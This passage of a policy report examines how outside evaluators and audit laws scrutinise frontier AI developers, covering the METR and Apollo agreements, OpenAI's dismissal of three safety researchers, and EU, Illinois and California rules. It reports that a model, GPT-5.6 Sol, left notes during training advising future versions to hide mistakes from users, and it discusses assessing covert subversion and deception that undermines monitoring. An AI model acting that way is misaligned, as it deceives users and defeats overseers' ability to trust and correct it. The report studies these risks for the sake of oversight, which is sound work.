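| Highest | Close to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier |

SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. Anthropic described all its partnerships except METR's as early-stage, with more limited rights, so readers need to know an embedded evaluator's tier to understand what access and rights it has.

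Anthropic compared METR's role to that of bank examiners, whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag that large banks get whole teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades, and that six people can't audit a leading AI company. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. His firm sells security services, but his point about staffing is hard to dispute. METR also lacks a bank examiner's regulatory authority and is there because Anthropic invited it.

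METR's heavily redacted November study of Anthropic's research was an early test of these terms. Anthropic could remove much of the evidence, but METR could still publish an uncomfortable estimate and tell readers how much had been removed.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators learn a lot from talking with staff, so employees need to know they can speak safely. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

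OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a 9 October statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It declined to discuss individual cases further. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

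The researchers believe OpenAI punished them for speaking about safety or working with outsiders. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He suspected he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied ever sharing its intellectual property. Wang warned that remaining employees would be afraid to speak.

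Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence which account is right. OpenAI has not published the details that would support its accusation, and the researchers can't prove the company's motive. Both sides seem to agree that contact with an outside organisation was part of the case, but they disagree about whether it broke a rule or gave OpenAI a pretext.

Either way, the case may discourage employees from talking to evaluators. If OpenAI is right, even a person whose job was to help METR could misjudge what he was allowed to share. The remedy would be to give both sides, before the work begins, a written list of what staff may tell an evaluator. Anthropic's rule is simpler because it excludes a few categories of information and encourages employees to share the rest.

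The three wrote to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, asking the company to keep working with outside researchers and to support open discussion between those researchers and its staff. Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. In November, METR was among the organisations it chose.

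### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In the announcement, which ITPro and Zvi quote at length, OpenAI offers each assessor resources based on what its evaluation requires. The first assessments cover models during training and internal use. The assessors can publish their findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information.

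| Assessor | What it examines | Access to models, records and staff |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Relevant code, data, training records and checkpoints; employees OpenAI has selected |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what its own tests may have missed | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run |
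| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Models, safety documents and researchers OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

METR may study only one run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, but within that run it sets its own priorities and decides which searches and experiments to try. That is an improvement on the Hugging Face investigation, which had to cover seven questions agreed in advance. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is smaller than METR proposed in October. According to Mother Jones, METR had said that evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment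 of the company's monitoring.

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests don't provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo needs inside access to check the claim about training. OpenAI had found that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising future versions to hide mistakes from users. Apollo can examine the reasoning and rewards recorded in training to see whether the process encouraged such behaviour, whereas a tester with only the finished model would have to guess.

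OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold or redact anything merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, even evidence for a main conclusion, but Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims, and each will list the questions it couldn't assess.

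### What Apollo may do with an employee's statement

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer tells Apollo that her team dropped a test because the model kept failing it. Apollo searches the records it can see. If it finds the old test and the failing scores, it can publish the finding without the engineer's statement. If it finds nothing, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI might confirm the story or explain that the team dropped the test because it was faulty. If OpenAI declines, readers learn that something relevant about the tests is missing, but not what the engineer said.

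There is a sensible reason for the rule. Employees can be mistaken, and a remark over lunch shouldn't appear in a public report as an established fact. A journalist would also look for confirmation but, unlike Apollo, can sometimes publish an account that the company won't confirm, after weighing how reliable the source is.

The rule could also expose the employee. When Apollo requests an attestation, OpenAI learns what Apollo has heard, and if only three people knew about the test, the company could probably work out who had talked. After the October dismissals, some employees may not take that risk. Evaluators can protect sources by looking for documents first and by requesting attestations in batches that cover several teams.

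### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics mainly complain that these assessors have much less freedom than an employee. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

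Von Arx also says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. People often mention a problem to colleagues long before they write a formal document about it. Assessors who see only the documents they request have to know what to request, and if they can talk only to an approved list of contacts, they are much less likely than employees to come across a problem by accident.

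Korbak, by then a former employee, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to retreat from quietly. Zvi notes that the company presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. He welcomes the assessments and the choice of partners, but says the terms do not meet Altman's pledge.

OpenAI answers that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and there is a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Apollo itself called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

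Evaluators get deeper access than they did before GPT-5's release, including to training records that outsiders have rarely seen. But the terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised. The lack of standards is a weak excuse, because the Forum had published its conditions two months earlier and Anthropic had already given METR broader access. OpenAI called this a first phase, so the next agreements will be better evidence of whether it is retreating from that promise.

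### Measured against the Forum's letter

The agreement between Anthropic and METR comes closest to the letter's conditions on access and transparency. It still falls short on access because it makes an exception for model architecture, and the letter doesn't. That exception could matter for safety if, for example, a new architecture let a model do more of its reasoning in a form people can't read. Both competitors and evaluators of Anthropic's monitoring would want to know about such a change.

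Accenture has the clearest problem with independence. The letter allows the company to pay evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings, but it rules out other significant commercial business. It is hard to see how a joint business group wouldn't count as that. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* summarises Anthropic's own criteria as excluding evaluators who hold shares in the developer or receive funding from it, and the arrangement seems to conflict with those too.

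Goodfire is harder to judge. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models, and Zvi compares the arrangement to contract work. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but a company that OpenAI considered buying is in an unusual position as its assessor. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it should count as help for the internal team unless Goodfire also publishes findings that are unwelcome to OpenAI.

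OpenAI announced four organisations at once, more than Anthropic did, but all four are working on alignment and safeguards. Anthropic's partners also cover biological and chemical risks. Both companies choose their own evaluators, so neither has to let in an organisation it expects to be hostile.

METR is better protected than most against financial retaliation. It takes no payment from the companies, and in August it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments over the previous six months. A company could still decline to invite it back, and METR's account of the Hugging Face investigation shows that it thinks about this risk while drafting.

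The letter protects evaluators against retaliation but doesn't mention the employees who talk to them. An evaluator who loses access can go to another company or publish a complaint, while an employee can lose a job and, as Korbak's account shows, may never get the reason in writing. The condition on retaliation should cover employees too. Until it does, evaluators should ask the company for a written promise not to punish employees who answer their questions in good faith, and for a direct way to reach the board if the company breaks that promise.

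## Reporting to governments and under audit laws

Embedded evaluators work at AI companies by invitation, but governments have begun to require some outside scrutiny. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a developer to open its models to inspection, and from January 2028 Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. These rules make it harder for developers to refuse scrutiny, but they differ in how much of what inspectors and auditors find reaches the authorities.

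### Government institutes that test by agreement

In the cases described so far, UK AISI and US CAISI tested models by agreement with developers and saw what the developers chose to show them. They reported flaws to the developer first, in private and with enough detail for engineers to repeat an attack. This helped developers fix the flaws, but the public learned less, and mostly from the companies' own accounts. When neither institute has published anything about a model, outsiders can't tell whether it did well, did badly or was never tested.

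Under a voluntary agreement, the developer also still decides whether to release a model. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 although UK AISI had been unable to verify its final safeguards. Governments can intervene in other ways, as the US reportedly did when it suspended access to Claude Fable 5. But if developers expected a suspension after every bad result, they might show the institutes fewer unreleased models.

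### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, and models released before the rules took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A developer can show that it complies by following the Code of Practice or by another method, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

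The Code's safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Signatories agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to these models, including versions with very few safeguards, unless equally safe models are available. Signatories must publish how they select evaluators and can't train models on the evaluators' inputs and outputs without explicit consent.

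Signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test and publish in good faith. In return, evaluators must avoid disrupting the model, endangering the public or using their findings as a threat, and must handle sensitive data and disclosure responsibly. The company's disclosure policy must allow publication within 30 business days, unless a higher systemic risk justifies a longer wait. That is about six weeks, less than half the 90 days in the 2024 safe harbour proposal. The promise accompanies the rules on evaluators who receive access from the company, so it may not cover uninvited researchers.

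The company, rather than the tester, reports to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models. The company sends its unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it and submits a report on each model before release. That report covers external evaluations, so testers should ask to see how it describes their findings before the company submits it.

### The Commission's own evaluations

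Under the Code, the company still picks its evaluators, but the European Commission can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the procedure.

The Commission first issues a decision that states what access it wants and by when. It can ask for the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for every level of access that the company's employees have. By comparison, Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes details of model architecture. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of the evaluation, so that staff can't see the questions and adapt the model to them.

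The Commission can find experts through an open call, a standing list, its scientific panel or a procurement procedure. To judge their independence, it considers shared ownership, management or staff, and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and keep what they learn confidential. A developer can give the Commission reasons for doubting an expert, but only the Commission can end the appointment.

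If the Commission is considering a fine, the developer has at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. In urgent cases the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings, including by keeping a model off the market. Urgent action requires both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and an initial finding that the developer has infringed the Act, so a bad test result alone is not enough.

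The regulation has no provision on publishing evaluation results. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, had asked the Commission to publish redacted summaries. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, also wanted experts to declare their interests and the Commission to remove those whose independence was compromised. The final text includes both measures. It does not explicitly adopt two of Uuk's other requests, that the Commission test models both with and without safeguards and that civil society groups be able to submit evidence. The Commission may still test models both ways or accept such evidence, but testers have no guarantee that it will.

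### The annual audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law's audit requirement has no counterpart in California or New York law. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

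The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an audit of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor checks whether they followed the act's rules on that framework and on related disclosures, but doesn't have to decide whether the models are safe.

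The developer chooses the auditor, who must be competent to do the work and have access to experts in the safety of these models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking.

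The audit report has to cover:

- whether the developer substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviation and recommendations for improvement;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce them;
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed;
- the people involved, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed those conflicts;
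- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Suppose a developer's framework promises outside testers three weeks with every new model, but the company gives them only eight days before releasing one. The auditor compares the access records with the framework and reports the deviation. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The Attorney General can sue the company for violating its framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

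The first penalty would be less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the audit, and could pay for roughly two or three limited audits at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimated. The money alone is therefore a weak deterrent. A company may worry more about an adverse report on its own website.

The developer can redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. Even when officials ask for the report, the act gives them access "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted audit report that officials hold from public-records requests, so legislators evidently thought officials might obtain one, but the audit clause does not require the developer to provide it.

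Under the law, developers can't stop staff who handle the risk of serious incidents from warning the agency, the Attorney General or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger, and can't retaliate against staff who do. The clause doesn't mention outside auditors, so they lack this protection, and developers can bind them to confidentiality. Before starting work, an auditor should therefore negotiate a right to warn the authorities.

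### California and New York

California instead began by regulating AI auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the requirements and criteria, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

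Under SB 813, nobody has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. Each designated organisation sends the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods, funding and governance, but doesn't have to include its findings about any company. An audit's main legal effect is in lawsuits over harm from an AI system, where the court can consider that an audit took place, but that doesn't decide the outcome.

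An earlier version of the bill gave civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). Immunity would have been a strong incentive to seek certification, but it would also have rewarded companies for finding the most lenient certifier, leaving anyone the model later harmed worse off. Without immunity, developers have less reason to volunteer, but a mistaken certificate is less dangerous.

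New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to disclose how they manage risks and to report incidents, but it doesn't require an outside audit. The table compares the other rules.

| | EU Code of Practice | Commission evaluation | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key dates | Rules since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Powers since 2 August 2026; detailed procedure since 10 August | In force 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Signed 9 September 2026; SB 813 criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
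| Who must be tested | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Any provider of a general-purpose model that the Commission decides to evaluate | Developers above the computing and revenue thresholds | Nobody, under SB 813 |
| Who may test | Independent evaluators who meet the company's criteria | The Commission or experts it appoints | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Auditors that the state designates or registers |
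| What the report contains | The company's account of risks, safeguards and external evaluations | No set contents | Compliance, deviations, internal controls, methods and conflicts | The auditor's methods, funding and governance |
| Who receives it | The AI Office | The Commission | The developer; then officials and the public, with redactions | The state agency and the legislature |
| What protects the tester | A promise not to retaliate against good-faith evaluators | Appointment by the Commission | A fee that can't depend on the result | A fee that can't depend on the result; freedom from the client's control |

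Lawyers disagree about how well the state laws fit together. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork, while *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes a common model, because Illinois closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two states. Both views are reasonable, since a company can probably reuse much of its paperwork across the three states, but only Illinois will require the audit.

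### Reporting without an official role

Most flaws in this report would not be reported to an authority under the Illinois law. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A chatbot giving thousands of parents the wrong painkiller dose would not meet this definition.

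Illinois must set up a way for the public to report "critical safety incidents". A report includes the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Qualifying incidents include loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception by a model that undermines its developer's monitoring and materially raises catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count, so the definition excludes most red-teaming results.

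Officials must review incident reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. An outside tester should therefore send the evidence to the developer as well. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident once it has enough facts to reasonably believe that one occurred, and 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A well-documented message from an outsider could trigger either deadline.

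In the EU, a business that builds products on someone else's model can complain to the authorities about the model's developer. If the complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must let the business comment before closing the proceedings without a decision. Uuk warns that such a business may depend on the developer and could lose access or face higher prices after complaining. The regulation has no specific rule keeping the complainant's identity secret, so a business should ask about confidentiality before filing.

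### Promises without legal force

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. It may have encouraged OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors, but it gives evaluators no legal right to enter a company or publish findings. The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal, so it doesn't give them these rights either.

Illinois will let a developer comply with a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's requirements, but only if the federal document requires independent audits and incident reports that are at least substantially equivalent. A voluntary accord would not seem to qualify.

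### What governments agree a test should record

Audit laws specify little about how to test a model. Ten governments and blocs, including the UK, the US and the EU, have begun to agree on methods through their AI institutes' International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* gives outside evaluators guidance on tests graded by software, often by another model.

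Before testing, evaluators should write down why they are doing it and exactly what they intend to measure. They should then record:

- the model's version, its provider, the version of the test code and all settings;
- whether the safeguards were on, and why;
- every change they made to the prompts, the reason for it and its effect;
- complete logs from both the tested model and the judge;
- the uncertainty in the result, and any sign that the model cheated or recognised the test.

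The guidance is particularly firm about keeping the questions for the final score separate from those used to adjust the prompts. An evaluator who uses the same questions for both may find settings that suit only those questions, and overrate the model. With 400 questions, an evaluator might study four closely, adjust the prompts on 300 and keep the other 96 unseen until the final run.

The agreement is narrow because the document excludes red-teaming, tests of AI agents, studies of how likely a model is to misbehave, and the interpretation of results. It would not cover CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, which was red-teaming of an AI agent. An auditor can use the document to check whether a developer ran its automated tests properly, but not to decide whether the results justify releasing a model.

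### Should outside audits be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsory audits is that auditors' access no longer depends on the developer's goodwill. METR admitted that concern about this dependence had influenced its Hugging Face report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the new law as part of a broader shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Under such a law, a company can't respond to an unwelcome report by ending outside audits, and the findings go to someone who can take the company to court.

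Illinois achieves only part of this. Because the developer hires the auditor, it can look for a more agreeable one the next year, as banks once did with credit-rating agencies. Officials also see only what the developer hasn't redacted. The Commission's system is stronger on both points because the Commission appoints its own experts and receives their findings directly. However, the Commission decides which models to evaluate and when, while Illinois requires an audit every year whether or not officials suspect a problem.

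The Illinois audit remains contentious among some industry groups, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. One objection to compulsory audits is that they can become box-ticking. The developer in the earlier example failed because it promised three weeks of testing. The auditor would have had much less to report if the developer had promised only "appropriate" time, so the law gives developers a reason to promise less.

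This objection is serious, but it has partial answers. The framework must address ten subjects, including how the company sets its danger thresholds and uses outside testers, and anyone can read it and criticise a vague promise. A company that materially weakens its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The auditor also assesses internal controls, which may reveal that staff ignore the company's rules. A framework can still be weak despite these requirements, so a clean audit is evidence that the company kept its promises rather than that its models are safe.

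Opponents can also point to the shortage of auditors. Uuk calls the pool of qualified candidates very limited and has proposed that the EU accept experts straight from AI companies until August 2028. California's designations may come too late to help Illinois, because California's criteria are due the day the Illinois audits begin. However, the Illinois thresholds exclude smaller companies, and checking compliance takes different skills from finding jailbreaks. An established audit firm could hire technical specialists for the work, but it would need to give them enough authority to challenge a developer's explanations.

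A third objection is that laws may lock in standards before anyone knows which tests work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds no stable scientific consensus and notes that most existing standards for managing AI risk were written for narrower systems. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but this gives them little guidance where AI evaluators haven't yet agreed on what those are.

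That is a good reason not to write particular tests into law, and these laws mostly don't. Illinois specifies what the auditor must report but leaves the choice of tests to the developer's framework, which the developer must review every year. California's agency must revise its criteria as technology and practice change. Early audits will probably vary in quality as a result, but waiting for a consensus would let developers refuse outside scrutiny in the meantime.
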